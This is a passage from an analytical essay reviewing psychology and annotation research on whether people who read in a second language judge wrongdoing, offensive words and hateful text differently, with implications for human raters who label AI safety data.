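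Both teams tried to guard against misunderstanding. Hayakawa and colleagues made people pass a reading question and translate a dilemma afterwards. Peressotti and colleagues let people say that they hadn't understood, which they did for fewer than 1% of dilemmas. But a reader can understand the story and still miss the detail about the paint, particularly after a dozen similar stories. Kirova and colleagues found that people who reported understanding the English dilemmas better showed more concern for both rules and outcomes. This fits careless or incomplete reading as well as it fits weaker emotion.

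Evidence on proficiency doesn't settle what changes in the judge. In Hayakawa and colleagues' data, people with weaker second-language skills had lower concern for outcomes in two experiments, and proficiency was unrelated to concern for rules. In Peressotti and colleagues' study, by contrast, the decline in concern for rules was concentrated among people who did worse on a language test. Self-rated skill predicted nothing in that study, perhaps because people judge their own skill badly. Those who had just read the dilemmas in English rated their English higher than those who had read them in Italian.

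There is some evidence that people's feelings change in L2. In the two experiments where Hayakawa and colleagues measured empathy, people reported slightly less of it in L2 (*d* = 0.25 and 0.22, neither quite significant). In the second, more empathic people showed more concern for both rules and outcomes, as one would expect if they empathize with everyone in the story. The researchers estimated that empathy and two measures of thinking style together explained 26% and 40% of the decline in concern for rules in the two experiments, and that empathy contributed a little under half of that.

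The evidence for premise 2 is therefore stronger for the footbridge dilemma than for large sets of dilemmas. Guessing can't plausibly explain Costa and colleagues' 26-point shift, and Geipel and colleagues' students answered the train question as well in L2 as in L1. The smaller declines in the modelling studies could be real, but modest inattention would produce much the same results. More deliberation is very probably not the cause. The evidence is mixed on whether the cause is weaker emotion or poorer access to norms, and both may contribute, since lower concern for rules is consistent with either.

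### A rater who uses English every day

In five of Hayakawa and colleagues' six experiments, participants had spent an average of five months or less in a country where people speak their second language. But the rater in Manila might have worked in English for ten years.

If weaker emotion is the cause, the effect on a rater depends on how else she has used English. Kirova and colleagues argue that people who become very proficient have usually dealt with native speakers and real-life material, which gives the language emotional force. Someone who has quarrelled with a landlord in English will probably hear the threat in "you will regret it if this goes on". If she uses English only at work, a gap between her judgments in English and in her first language could remain for insults and threats, but there is little reason to expect one for a wrong drug dose. The Mandarin speakers in the United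 States found illnesses less bad in English, so we shouldn't assume that the gap closes.

The effect of poorer access to norms should depend on where she learned them. If she learned the relevant rules from her parents, they are tied to Tagalog, and she should be more lenient in English. If they are the rules of schools, newspapers and public offices, she may have learned many of them in English and could be as strict in English as in Tagalog, or stricter. Written guidelines should narrow any difference because they put the rule in front of her. What remains would show mainly in borderline cases that the guidelines leave to her own sense of what is acceptable.

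Reading in a second language should put little mental load on a fluent rater most of the time, but the load should return when she reads slang or a long conversation, or nears the end of a shift. It would make her ratings less consistent, but not necessarily more lenient. If the foreign-language effect comes from more deliberation, she should show almost none of it, because she has no reason to slow down over a text she reads easily.

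## From dilemmas to ratings of wrongdoing and offence

Testing premise 3, that the foreign-language effect carries over to ratings of harm and offence, requires tasks closer to a safety rater's work than the trolley dilemmas are. A safety rater scores what someone else has written, usually with no benefit to weigh against the harm. Psychologists have studied how wrong people think an act is and how offensive they find a word, and they tend to find opposite effects for the two ratings.

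### Judging what other people do

In *How Foreign Language Shapes Moral Judgment*, a companion to their paper on the footbridge and the lost wallet, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) gave students stories about offensive but fairly harmless acts. In one story, a man cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. In another, a brother and sister have sex once, with contraception, and keep it secret. A student copies answers in an exam, and a woman cuts up a national flag and cleans the toilet with it. The students read the stories in a randomly assigned language and scored each act from 0 (perfectly ok) to 9 (extremely wrong). In the last of the four studies, the flag story was replaced with one about a manager who tries to give a friend all of a shared bonus.

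| Native and foreign language | People | Acts | Wrongness in L1 | Wrongness in L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, English | 38 | All four | 4.91 | 3.57 |
| Italian, English | 60 | All four | 6.55 | 5.40 |
| Italian, English | 78 | Dog and incest | 8.47 | 7.75 |
| Italian, English | the same 78 | Exam and flag | 5.68 | 5.59 |
| Italian, German | 74 | Dog, incest, exam and bonus | 7.65 | 6.77 |

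Apart from the exam and flag stories in the third study, the students judged the acts more mildly in L2, with a *d* between about 0.5 and 0.9. (As with the ratings of nuclear power and pesticides, *d* would be smaller for single ratings.)

The 74 students in the last study also rated 15 everyday offences, such as selling someone a defective car or failing to vote in a minor election. On a scale from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong), their average rating was 2.94 in Italian and 2.67 in German, a difference equivalent to about one answer in four dropping by one point. Thirteen of the 15 offences had lower average ratings in German. This result is clearer than Zhu and colleagues' small average effect for everyday wrongdoing would suggest.

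Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. The students translated the stories afterwards, and only two of them got one wrong. Geipel and colleagues also argue that the students weren't simply choosing lower numbers in German, because language made no difference to two stories without moral content, in which someone takes a cheap train or buys a generic headache medicine. But nearly everyone should rate those stories at or close to 0, the bottom of the scale, so they are a poor test of whether students choose lower numbers in German.

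More proficient students judged the acts more harshly, but this correlation is limited evidence that the effect fades with skill. The researchers gave everyone in the native-language group the highest possible proficiency score, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between the two groups.

Crimes give a similar result in a larger sample. Woumans, Van der Cruyssen and Duyck, in *Crime and Punishment*, had 512 Dutch-speaking psychology students in Belgium read four real murder cases from a magazine, in Dutch or English, and mark the severity of each on a line from 0 to 9. Some read about "the wife" who killed her husband, and others read that "you" had killed him. This made no difference to their ratings, so the effect doesn't depend on imagining oneself as the culprit. The ratings for the versions about someone else, which are more like a rater's material, were:

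| Case | Dutch | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wife kills her husband to be free for affairs | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Two sisters kill the father who abused them | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| A husband strangles his wife for her money | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| A rich man kills his pregnant wife and blames someone else | 7.9 | 7.5 |

The effects for single cases convert to roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, after adjusting for students' self-rated English and understanding of each case. Students who reported understanding less gave lower ratings in two of the four cases. Since self-ratings measure comprehension imperfectly, some of the remaining difference may come from missed details.

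The effect also appears with real events and spoken language. In *How language and emotional intelligence shape judgements of real-life moral transgressions* (2023), Mavrou, Lorette and colleagues showed television news reports of mild, medium and extreme offences to 209 Greek and 187 Hungarian speakers. Those who watched in English found the acts less offensive and proposed milder punishments. Weaker emotion helped explain these differences only for the extreme cases.

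English itself might explain these results, as it might for the ratings of illnesses. Geipel and colleagues used German as the foreign language in one study, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But their results would also fit a ranking of languages in which Italian draws the harshest ratings, German the next harshest and English the mildest. None of these experiments had native English speakers judge the same acts in a foreign language, so nobody has ruled this out.

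### Leniency and compression

Most of these studies used serious wrongs, which makes it hard to tell two patterns apart. People might judge everything more leniently in L2, or they might compress the scale, rating bad things as less bad and harmless things as worse. The table illustrates both patterns with invented scores, from 0 (harmless) to 10, for three messages to a neighbour.

| Message | L1 | L2, uniform leniency | L2, compressed scale |
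| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Could you turn it down a bit?" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "You will regret it if this goes on" | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| "I will burn your house down" | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The arson threat drops to 8 either way, so only the milder messages distinguish the patterns. If a project counts scores of 5 and above as harmful, leniency changes the middle message's label to safe, while compression changes no labels. If the project sends only messages that score at least 9 for urgent review, it misses the arson threat under either pattern. Compression leaves the average at 5, so a project that compared only the average scores of its L1 and L2 raters would not detect it.

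Random answering can look like compression too. If a quarter of the raters choose numbers at random and average 5, while the rest answer as they would in L1, the group averages are exactly those in the last column. The individual scores would differ, though, because most raters would still give the arson threat a 9 and a few would give it a 2 or a 3, whereas with real compression most would give it about 8.

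We can't tell leniency from compression in the murder cases, because all of them scored above 6 in both languages. But among the German students who judged the dog, incest, exam and flag stories, the average rating fell from 4.91 to 3.57, from just above the middle of the scale to well below it. Compression towards the middle can't explain that. The 78 Italian students' ratings fit compression better, because they fell for the two acts the students thought worst and barely moved for the two milder ones. The train and medicine stories count against compression, which should have raised their scores.

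*Understanding the impact of foreign language on social norms through lies* (Hu and Navarrete, 2024) tested whether social norms have less influence in L2, which should make people more tolerant of acts that break a norm and less approving of acts that follow one. The participants were native Italian speakers with good English, recruited through Prolific. In one experiment, 85 people rated how acceptable it was to tell a "black" lie, such as denying an affair, or a white lie, such as praising a friend's bad cooking. In another, 89 rated white lies against the blunt truth in the same situations.

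| | Scale | Italian | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black lies | 1 to 8 | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| White lies | 1 to 8 | 5.77 | 5.30 |
| White lies | 0 to 100 | 57.2 | 53.6 |
| Blunt truths | 0 to 100 | 63.8 | 66.9 |

In the first experiment, the gap between the two kinds of lie shrank from 2.4 points to 1.8, as compression predicts. A translation error removed one white lie from the Italian version only, which may account for a little of this. Hu and Navarrete interpret the other experiment as showing the same weakening of norms, because they treat the white lie as the polite norm and the blunt truth as the violation. But the participants found the blunt truth more acceptable in both languages, and the gap widened in English, from about 7 points to 13. By the participants' own standards, then, the ratings moved further apart instead of compressing. The researchers' average effect over four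 experiments (*d* = 0.27) seems to depend on the same assumption about which act follows the norm.

The difference between language groups is also probably somewhat less certain than the statistics suggest, because the researchers' model allows some people to be more tolerant than others overall, but not to distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of statement. In the remaining two experiments, about what people would do themselves, the gap was smaller in English, but not significantly so. The clearest finding for a rater's work is that neither experiment on other people's behaviour showed any general leniency in English.

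Another study gives further reason to doubt that leniency is uniform. Rühle and Lev-Ari (2025), in *Do native and non-native speakers make different judicial decisions?*, found that non-native speakers of English took less account than native speakers of emotional circumstances that partly excuse a crime. If people also do this when they switch to a second language, they could judge someone who lashed out under provocation more harshly. Yet the Belgian students' ratings of the sisters who killed their abusive father fell in English by about as much as their ratings of the other murders.

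People may also apply the standards of the culture they associate with a language. *Foreign cultural norms are better accepted in the second language* (2025) reports that Chinese speakers of English accepted statements that fit British culture more readily when they read them in English than in Chinese. This greater tolerance for British norms wouldn't necessarily extend to a threat or a racist joke.

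### Chagga and Swahili

Most of the people in these experiments learned their L2 at school and live among people who speak their L1. In *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) tested a different group, 103 native speakers of Chagga in Tanzania. Chagga is a local language that schools don't teach, while Swahili is the national language. Each person heard two stories, both in Chagga or both in Swahili, about a man who saves five people from a wildebeest stampede. In one, he steers the herd towards a single villager. In the other, he asks an unsuspecting person to make a loud noise, which draws the animals to that person.

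On ten-point scales, people rated the man 1.15 points more moral in Swahili than in Chagga (95% interval 0.50 to 1.80) and about one point braver. These differences are large, but their cause is unclear because the man sacrificed somebody in both stories. People may have approved more of saving the five, minded the killing less, or given higher numbers to everything in Swahili. A story in which he refuses to sacrifice anyone would have helped separate these explanations.

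The two ratings were also more closely correlated in Swahili. In the story about the noise, ratings of the man's bravery strongly predicted ratings of his morality in Swahili, but hardly at all in Chagga. Perhaps people formed one overall impression in Swahili and used it for both ratings. A rater who did the same when scoring a reply for harm, rudeness and honesty would give less independent scores. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive.

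The experiment makes it less likely that the effect needs a language that people hardly use after they leave the classroom, but it doesn't establish Bialek and colleagues' conclusion that the effect extends to any non-native language, however people learn it. They assumed that participants had picked up Swahili informally, and they didn't measure how well anyone spoke it. Swahili is the language of instruction in Tanzania's public primary schools, so many participants had probably learned it both in class and outside. One interpreter translated the stories, and nobody independently checked the translations. The researchers also cite a study of the Hadza, another Tanzanian people, whose willingness to sacrifice someone rose by about 6 percentage points in a foreign language, though the increase wasn't quite statistically significant.

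The result is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Italy's regional languages. Italians were more willing to push the man in the language of the home, while Tanzanians were more approving of a sacrifice in the national language. This is possibly because the Italians had spoken both languages since early childhood, so which language people learn first may matter more than where they use it. The Tanzanian experiment suggests that the rater in Manila would judge more mildly in English than in Tagalog, and the Italian experiments suggest that the rater would judge more strictly in English.

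### Offensive words

Raters also have to judge words, and a foreign word can have less emotional force even for a reader who knows it well. In *The emotional force of swearwords and taboo words*, Dewaele (2004) asked 1,039 multilinguals how strong swearwords and taboo words felt in each of their languages. The words felt strongest in the first language and weaker in each language learned later. They also felt stronger to people who had learned the language at least partly outside the classroom, spoke it better, or used it more often. One would therefore expect non-native raters to be too lenient about abuse in English.

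Dewaele found nearly the reverse for ratings of how offensive English words are. *Thirty shades of offensiveness* (2016) compared 1,159 native and 1,165 non-native users of English, who rated 30 words and phrases from 1 to 5. Most appeared in a short exclamation, such as "What an idiot!" According to the paper's text, non-native users found 29 of them more offensive than native users did, but its detailed results show 28, with no difference for "shit". Non-native users rated only "cunt" less offensive than native users did, though both groups considered it the most offensive.

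The paper gives average ranks, which are hard to interpret directly. We can convert them into the probability that a randomly chosen non-native user would rate a word higher than a randomly chosen native user, counting ties as half. A probability of 50% means no difference.

| Word or phrase | Non-native user's rating is higher |
| --- | --- |
| "jerk" | 75% |
| "idiot" | 74% |
| "silly" | 71% |
| "bitch" | 69% |
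| "prick" | 56% |
| "fucking hell" | 53% |
| "shit" | 50% |
| "cunt" | 46% |

Non-native users overrate mild words and underrate the strongest one, but they also overrate several strong insults, including "bitch", "bastard" and "arsehole", so the scale isn't neatly compressed. The average is 59% for the nine most offensive words and 65% for the other 21. Overall, non-native users are stricter, though slightly less so with the most offensive words. Dewaele (2018), in *Cunt*, examined the strongest word more closely and again found that non-native users underestimated its offensiveness, but the participants were the same, so this is not a replication.

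The differences among the non-native users look more like compression. Those who rated their spoken English more highly gave higher scores to "cunt", "prick" and "wanker" and lower scores to "fool", "silly" and "weird". People who had lived in an English-speaking country differed from the rest in much the same way. The correlations are small (at most 0.21), but they suggest that people learn to separate mild words from strong ones as they get to know a language.

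In an earlier experiment, Jay and Janschewitz (2008, *The pragmatics of swearing*) also found a narrower range of ratings among non-native speakers. They asked 68 native and 53 non-native English speakers at a Californian university to rate, from 1 to 7, the offensiveness of 81 situations, such as a dean saying "idiot" in a dorm room. The gap between the most and least taboo words was 2.74 points for native speakers and 2.34 for non-native speakers. Native speakers' ratings also differed more between a dean swearing and a student swearing.

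Native and non-native speakers had about the same average, but the non-native speakers differed widely by when they became fluent. Those who became fluent by age 11 averaged 3.01, and those who became fluent later averaged 4.13. Native speakers were in between, at about 3.5. A project that pooled early and late learners could conclude that its non-native raters agree with native speakers on average, although neither group does.

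### Feeling a word and knowing it

A swearword can feel weaker in L2 and still get a higher score for offensiveness. To explain this, Dewaele suggests that learners attach a "red flag" to such words because teachers avoid or warn against them. A learner may feel little on reading "jerk" but remember that it is rude and give it a high score to be safe. She may also know that "cunt" is rude without knowing how much worse it is than the other words.

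This explanation separates three things a rating can reflect: what a word means, how bad other people consider it, and how it feels to the reader. People in the 2016 survey also rated how well they understood each word, so the first can be examined separately. Non-native users were less sure than native users about 22 of the 30 words. If doubt about the meaning made them stricter, they should have overrated mainly those 22. But they overrated the other eight almost as much, with an average of 61% on the measure in the table, compared with 64% for the 22. "Fruitcake", which had the widest gap in understanding, scored only 55%, while "idiot", which both groups understood about equally well, scored 74%.

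So not knowing what a word means explains little of the overrating. Much more of it could come from not knowing how bad native speakers consider the word, which fits the finding that the gap between scores for strong and mild words grows with proficiency. But the survey compared different people, so some of the difference may come from nationality or upbringing. A German who rates "idiot" severely in English might rate the German *Idiot* just as severely. The participants were also unusually well educated volunteers (about a quarter had a doctorate), and not representative of the people who label text for AI companies.

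Premise 3 is plausible in that language can change ratings as well as choices in dilemmas, but the direction of the change probably depends on the text. "You will regret it if this goes on" contains no word that a teacher would have warned the rater in Manila about, so if the threat feels weaker to her in English, nothing in the wording offsets the lower score. "Turn it down, you idiot" is less menacing, but it contains an obvious insult, and she might rate it more severely than a native speaker would. If her batch contains many messages of both types, her average could match a native speaker's even though she underrates the threats and overrates the insults.

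## Tests on people who label hateful and abusive text

Suppose the rater in Manila labels "you will regret it if this goes on" harmless, and a rater in Ohio who grew up speaking English labels it harmful. The foreign-language effect is one possible reason, but there are two others, and annotation data usually mix all three:

| Cause | In this example | Comparison that would best isolate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
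| Language of the task | She would call the same message harmful in Tagalog | The same people labelling in L1 and in L2 |
| Proficiency | She doesn't know that "you will regret it" is a stock threat in English | People from one country whose English differs, labelling the same English text |
| Culture and values | She would find the message harmless in Tagalog too | People from different countries, each labelling in L1 |

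Premise 3 is only about the language of the task. The effect of that language is hard to separate from the effect of proficiency, because poor reading can look like a shift in judgment and a real shift may shrink as people's English improves.

Few datasets allow any of these comparisons. Sixteen people labelled toxicity for *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025). All were men from one country with some training in machine learning, and most were non-native speakers with professional English. If their labels differed from those of native speakers, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was their country, their level of English or reading in a second language, because most of them share all three. *ToxiREX* (2026) is unusual in listing each annotator's native language. One person who labelled its English comments grew up speaking Persian, and another labelled both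 Dutch and English, but the dataset has only a handful of annotators per language, which is too few for a comparison.

Some data show the pattern that the foreign-language effect predicts, but no one can separate the possible causes. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that raters were less likely to label English tweets sexist than Spanish ones. Only 24% of the people who rated the English tweets came from English-speaking countries, while 64% of those who rated the Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries, so the English group probably had more second-language readers. But the two groups read different tweets, and the researchers point out that Spanish grammar marks gender, which may make sexism more explicit.

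Comparisons of accuracy have similar problems. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), non-native moderators were worse than native speakers at identifying Korean hate speech. The researchers warn against blaming the moderators alone, because the non-native moderators judged 28 posts that require knowledge of Korean culture, and no native speakers were tested on the same posts.

### The same people in two languages

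*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports what seems to be the only experiment in which annotators label the same hateful text in both of their languages. Each person's labels in one language are compared with their own labels in the other, so culture and values stay the same.

Thirty native German speakers who were fluent in English were recruited through Prolific. They read a short definition of hateful speech, then labelled 96 comments from the Fox News website "hateful" or "not hateful". Many of the comments were about Black Lives Matter protests or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Each participant saw half the comments in the original English and half in a German translation. Between two and eight weeks later, they labelled all 96 again, half in the same language as before and half in the other.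 Twenty-eight people finished both rounds, and the results come from the 22 who passed every attention check.

| First round | Second round | Same label both times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 71.6% |
| German | German | 72.9% |
| English | German | 77.2% |
| German | English | 76.6% |

Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to agree with themselves less often when the language changed. Instead, people agreed with themselves slightly more often when it changed (76.9% of the time) than when it stayed the same (72.3%). This difference is probably due to chance. Eight of the 22 people were more consistent when the language stayed the same, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

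This is weak evidence that the foreign-language effect doesn't reach annotators, because the effect is a shift in one direction and self-agreement is very insensitive to such shifts. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of calling a certain comment hateful in German and a 50% chance in English. If they label it twice in German, the labels will match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and if they label it twice in English, with probability 0.50. The average for the same language is 0.51. If they label it once in each language, the probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, so the 10-point shift lowers agreement by only one percentage point.

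In general, if *p* is the chance of "hateful" in one language and *q* the chance in the other, and the two answers are otherwise independent, then

average agreement in the same language − agreement across languages = (*p* − *q*)².

Squaring makes small shifts almost invisible:

| Shift in the chance of "hateful" | Expected loss of self-agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.25 points |
| 10 points | 1 point |
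| 20 points | 4 points |
| 25 points | 6.25 points |

The experiment could therefore detect only large shifts. If English had shifted the labels on a typical comment by 25 points, about as much as a foreign language shifted the footbridge answers in Costa and colleagues' classroom studies, agreement should have fallen by around 6 points when the language changed. Instead it rose by nearly 5. With about 1,050 pairs of labels in each condition, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the expected fall and the observed rise. A shift of 10 points, large enough to worry a developer, would not have been detectable.

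The direction of the changes would be much more informative. The 22 people each labelled 48 comments in both languages, and about 244 of the resulting 1,056 pairs of labels didn't match. If language makes no difference, roughly 122 of those pairs should be "hateful" in German only and 122 in English only. If English lowers the chance of a "hateful" label by 10 points, the split should be about 175 in German only and 69 in English only. That difference would be hard to miss, even though labels of the same comment or by the same person tend to be correlated. They labelled some comments in English first and others in German first, so a general change in strictness between the two rounds would largely cancel out.

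Abercrombie and colleagues don't report this split, or even the share of comments that people labelled hateful in each language. They say they have put the full set of labels and the order of the items on GitHub. If the files show who saw which comment in which language, anyone could calculate the split in an afternoon.

The result would still need careful interpretation, because every participant was a native German speaker and every German comment was a translation. Experts edited Google Translate's output and tried to keep the level of abuse the same, but a translation can lose or gain force. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), for example, the same AI judge labelled more replies harmful after researchers translated them from Igbo or Swahili into English. If the Germans found the English comments more hateful, the originals might simply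 be more abusive than the translations. To find out, researchers would need to have native English speakers read the German versions.

Translation may have mattered, though the evidence is slight. Two native English speakers had already labelled the English text, and the German participants' majority label matched theirs for 74% of the comments in English and 69% in German. If reading in L2 were the main influence on labels, the Germans should have agreed more with the native English speakers when they, too, were reading in their own language. The gap is about five comments, so it may be due to chance. Abercrombie and colleagues also suspect that translation added ambiguity. They cite lower agreement on the German items, both between people and between one person's repeated labels. By their own figures, though, people were slightly more consistent with themselves when they read a comment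 twice in German than twice in English.

The experiment can't test the idea that second-language readers underrate threats and overrate insults. Only about a dozen of the comments contained an offensive term, and the two errors would partly cancel out in an overall count. The only check on participants' English was Prolific's filter for fluent speakers.

The experiment did establish that these labels are unsteady. People changed their minds about a quarter of the comments within a few weeks. One participant gave the same label in both rounds only 20% of the time, far less often than someone tossing a coin would, yet passed all eight attention checks. The checks were all clear cases of hate speech, so a person who called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the clearest cases hateful in the other would pass them while contradicting themselves on most of the comments. If that happened,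 the participant's standard shifted more between rounds than language could plausibly shift it. Such changes differ from person to person, though, so many should cancel out in a panel. The majority label was the same in both rounds for 88% of the comments.

Nobody seems to have repeated the design in 2025 or 2026 with more people or more languages. The closest recent attempt may be *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), in which native speakers of English, Urdu and Spanish labelled the same 510 English tweets. But each group had three members, and the purpose was to help the groups apply the guidelines in the same way. A difference between the groups could be due to culture as easily as to language.

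### Native and non-native labels of the same comments

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, compared native and non-native speakers on a larger scale. They selected 2,547 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks, including at least six native and six non-native speakers of English for each comment. They made three versions of this dataset, with labels from six native speakers, six non-native speakers, or three of each. They then trained 20 classifiers on each version and tested them on held-out comments. The table gives the average F1 scores.

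| Labels used in training | Tested against native labels | Tested against non-native labels | Tested against mixed labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.764 |
| Mixed | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.772 |

The classifiers trained on native labels were more sensitive, meaning that they caught a larger share of the attacks, while the rate of false alarms hardly differed. To get a sense of the size, imagine 500 comments of which 100 are attacks, and two classifiers that each flag 20 harmless comments by mistake. One that catches 83 of the attacks has an F1 score of 0.82, and one that catches 74 has a score of 0.76. The gap on the mixed labels could therefore mean that non-native labels lead a classifier to miss about nine more attacks in every hundred. (The 500 comments are invented, and the answer depends on how common attacks are.)

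Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native speakers seem to be generally better at identifying personal attacks, but their results on education suggest that some groups are simply readier to call a comment an attack. Classifiers trained on labels from people with no more than a high-school education were also more sensitive, and scored 0.873 on mixed labels, against 0.839 for those trained on labels from people with more education. A difference in readiness is a more likely explanation than education making people worse at recognising an insult. Non-native crowdworkers may also have had more schooling than native ones, in which case education would explain part of the difference between the two groups.

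A difference in standards doesn't explain everything. If non-native speakers had only drawn the line elsewhere, the classifiers trained on their labels should have predicted those labels best, but the classifiers trained on native labels did better (0.818 against 0.786). Perhaps all the classifiers flagged too few comments because they were trained on only about 2,000. If the native labels contained more attacks, classifiers trained on them would have flagged more comments and so scored better on every test. The paper doesn't give the share of comments that each group called an attack, which would show the direction and size of the difference in standards most simply. Random guessing by the non-native speakers is a less likely explanation, since they agreed with one another slightly more than the native speakers did (0.50 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

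The statistical test compares the scores of 20 classifiers with those of 20 others, and its p-value of 0.001 shows that the gap isn't due to chance variation in training. But all 40 classifiers draw on the same comments and the same pool of raters, so the test gives less assurance that the gap would recur with other comments and raters.

Even a well-established difference between native and non-native raters wouldn't be evidence of a foreign-language effect, because nobody assigned these people to a language. They all read English, and the data record whether English was their first language but not their proficiency or country. A Dutch translator and a beginner both count as non-native. Proficiency could explain a difference, since non-native speakers might notice every swearword on a Wikipedia talk page and still miss a sneer. The direction of the difference fits the studies in which people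 judged wrongdoing more mildly in a second language, but not Dewaele's survey, in which non-native users found most rude words more offensive than native users did.

*Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) varied both the language of the text and the raters' proficiency, but on a task with no moral content. Native English speakers and three groups of native Mandarin speakers (translators, students living abroad and general users) rated how close two English sentences were in meaning. The researchers compared these ratings with ratings of the same sentences in Chinese and concluded that the language of the text changes how people's ratings are distributed. The two distributions became more alike as Mandarin speakers were added to the English panel, so the raters' background may have mattered too. But the panel began with only five people, and adding any raters to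 a panel that small makes its ratings less erratic. If language affects even judgments of similarity in meaning, some of its effect on harm labels may have nothing to do with morals or emotion.

### Culture and values

Culture alone could explain the Wikipedia result. In 2024, Davani, Díaz and colleagues published the largest study of how people around the world perceive offensive text, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). All the comments were in English, and participants had to report a high level of English.

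The regional averages were lowest in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80), and highest in Latin America (1.13) and the Arab countries (1.19). Oceania should have had the highest average if second-language readers were more lenient and nothing else differed between regions, since most people in places like Australia and New Zealand are native English speakers. Brazil (above 1.2) and China (below 0.6) were near opposite ends of the range, although nearly everyone in both countries reads English as a second language.

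There could still be a foreign-language effect, because Brazilians might be even stricter in Portuguese and Chinese people stricter in Mandarin. But other differences between countries are big enough to hide one. The gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is about as large as the drop in the Belgian students' severity ratings when they read about murders in English.

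Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own understanding. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among those who received the definition but still clear, so written guidelines probably reduce the influence of culture without removing it.

Davani and colleagues also gave all participants a questionnaire about six moral concerns, and report that moral values matter far more than region. People who cared more about protecting others from harm, or about purity, rated comments as more offensive. In the statistical model, differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions.

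The 39.5% covers every stable difference between people, not just their moral values. It includes how they use a five-point scale and how well they read English. Moral values explain little of the variation. Someone whose score for care was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points higher. If these scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is a guess, care accounts for roughly half of one percent of the variation, about the same as region.

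The study also doesn't support the claim that a person's own values matter more than the values of their country, although individual values clearly do affect ratings within a country. The effect of individual care scores was significant and the effect of the country average was not, but the estimate for the country average was larger (0.27 against 0.14) and, with only 21 countries, very imprecise. Inferring a difference between two effects because one is significant and the other isn't is the mistake that Wickelmaier found in the research on risk.

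Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar conclusion in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, using 18,125 toxicity ratings by crowdworkers in 50 countries. Differences between countries were highly significant, but individuals differed more. Culture, and by extension language, can still affect a panel's average rating, because averaging reduces individual differences but not effects that all the members share. With Davani and colleagues' percentages, individual differences contribute 39.5 / 11, or about 3.6, to the average of a panel of 11 people from one country, which equals the combined contribution of country and region. In any larger panel, country and region contribute more than individual differences. An effect of reading in a second language would also remain in the average if everyone on the panel had it.

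Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) released data on each rater's age, gender, socio-economic status, country and region, but not their first language or level of English. Researchers therefore can't use the data to compare native and non-native speakers within Canada or Singapore, which would at least hold the country constant. The released ratings do include cases where participants answered that they didn't understand a comment, so researchers can compare how often people in different countries gave that answer.

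Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, restricted their study to countries where English is widely spoken. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Africa labelled each of 1,580 posts as hate speech or not, and the majority decided each country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. That figure overstates the cultural gap, because small panels often disagree by chance. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, compared with about 81% for two panels that the researchers drew at random from all the raters.

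Singapore and South Africa agreed with each other on 74% of posts, the least of any two countries in the study. They are also the only two where English is an official language but often not people's first. If reading in a second language were the main influence on these labels, the two countries' labels should have been similar. But raters within each of these countries also agreed least among themselves, so part of the disagreement between the countries is noise. Lee and colleagues also didn't record anyone's first language, and many of the Singaporeans may have grown up with English.

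Other features of the study probably exaggerated the role of culture. Lee and colleagues told people to label posts from their cultural perspective and to think about how others of their nationality would see the posts, which a rater for an AI company wouldn't normally do. They also recruited the Singaporeans through one platform, the Americans through another and everyone else through a third.

Their analysis of 400 disputed posts shows that the effects of culture and language are hard to separate even when the posts are read one by one. The most common source of disagreement was sarcasm, which depends on shared references and is among the last things people learn to recognise in a foreign language. Native speakers sometimes fail to understand English posts too. Australians chose "I don't know" for about 5% of the Australian posts and 14% of the South African ones.

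Culture can also raise some ratings and lower others. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the group that a comment targeted rated comments about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated comments about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of four datasets of harmful language, suggests that people's attitudes to the specific item explain more than broad categories such as gender. If the rater in Manila scores a slur against Filipinos higher than an American does, she may be reacting to an insult to people like her, and this could hide that she would have scored it even higher in Tagalog.

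If raters in Manila and Ohio produce the same average score, a developer can't conclude that working in English makes no difference, because the effects of a stricter culture and a more lenient reading of English could cancel out. The psychologists' experiments are still better evidence on premise 3 than anything measured on annotators so far. For people who read English as fluently as the German participants, a 25-point shift in hate-speech labels looks unlikely, but a shift of 5 or 10 points in either direction is entirely possible.

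## Who rates AI output, and in which language

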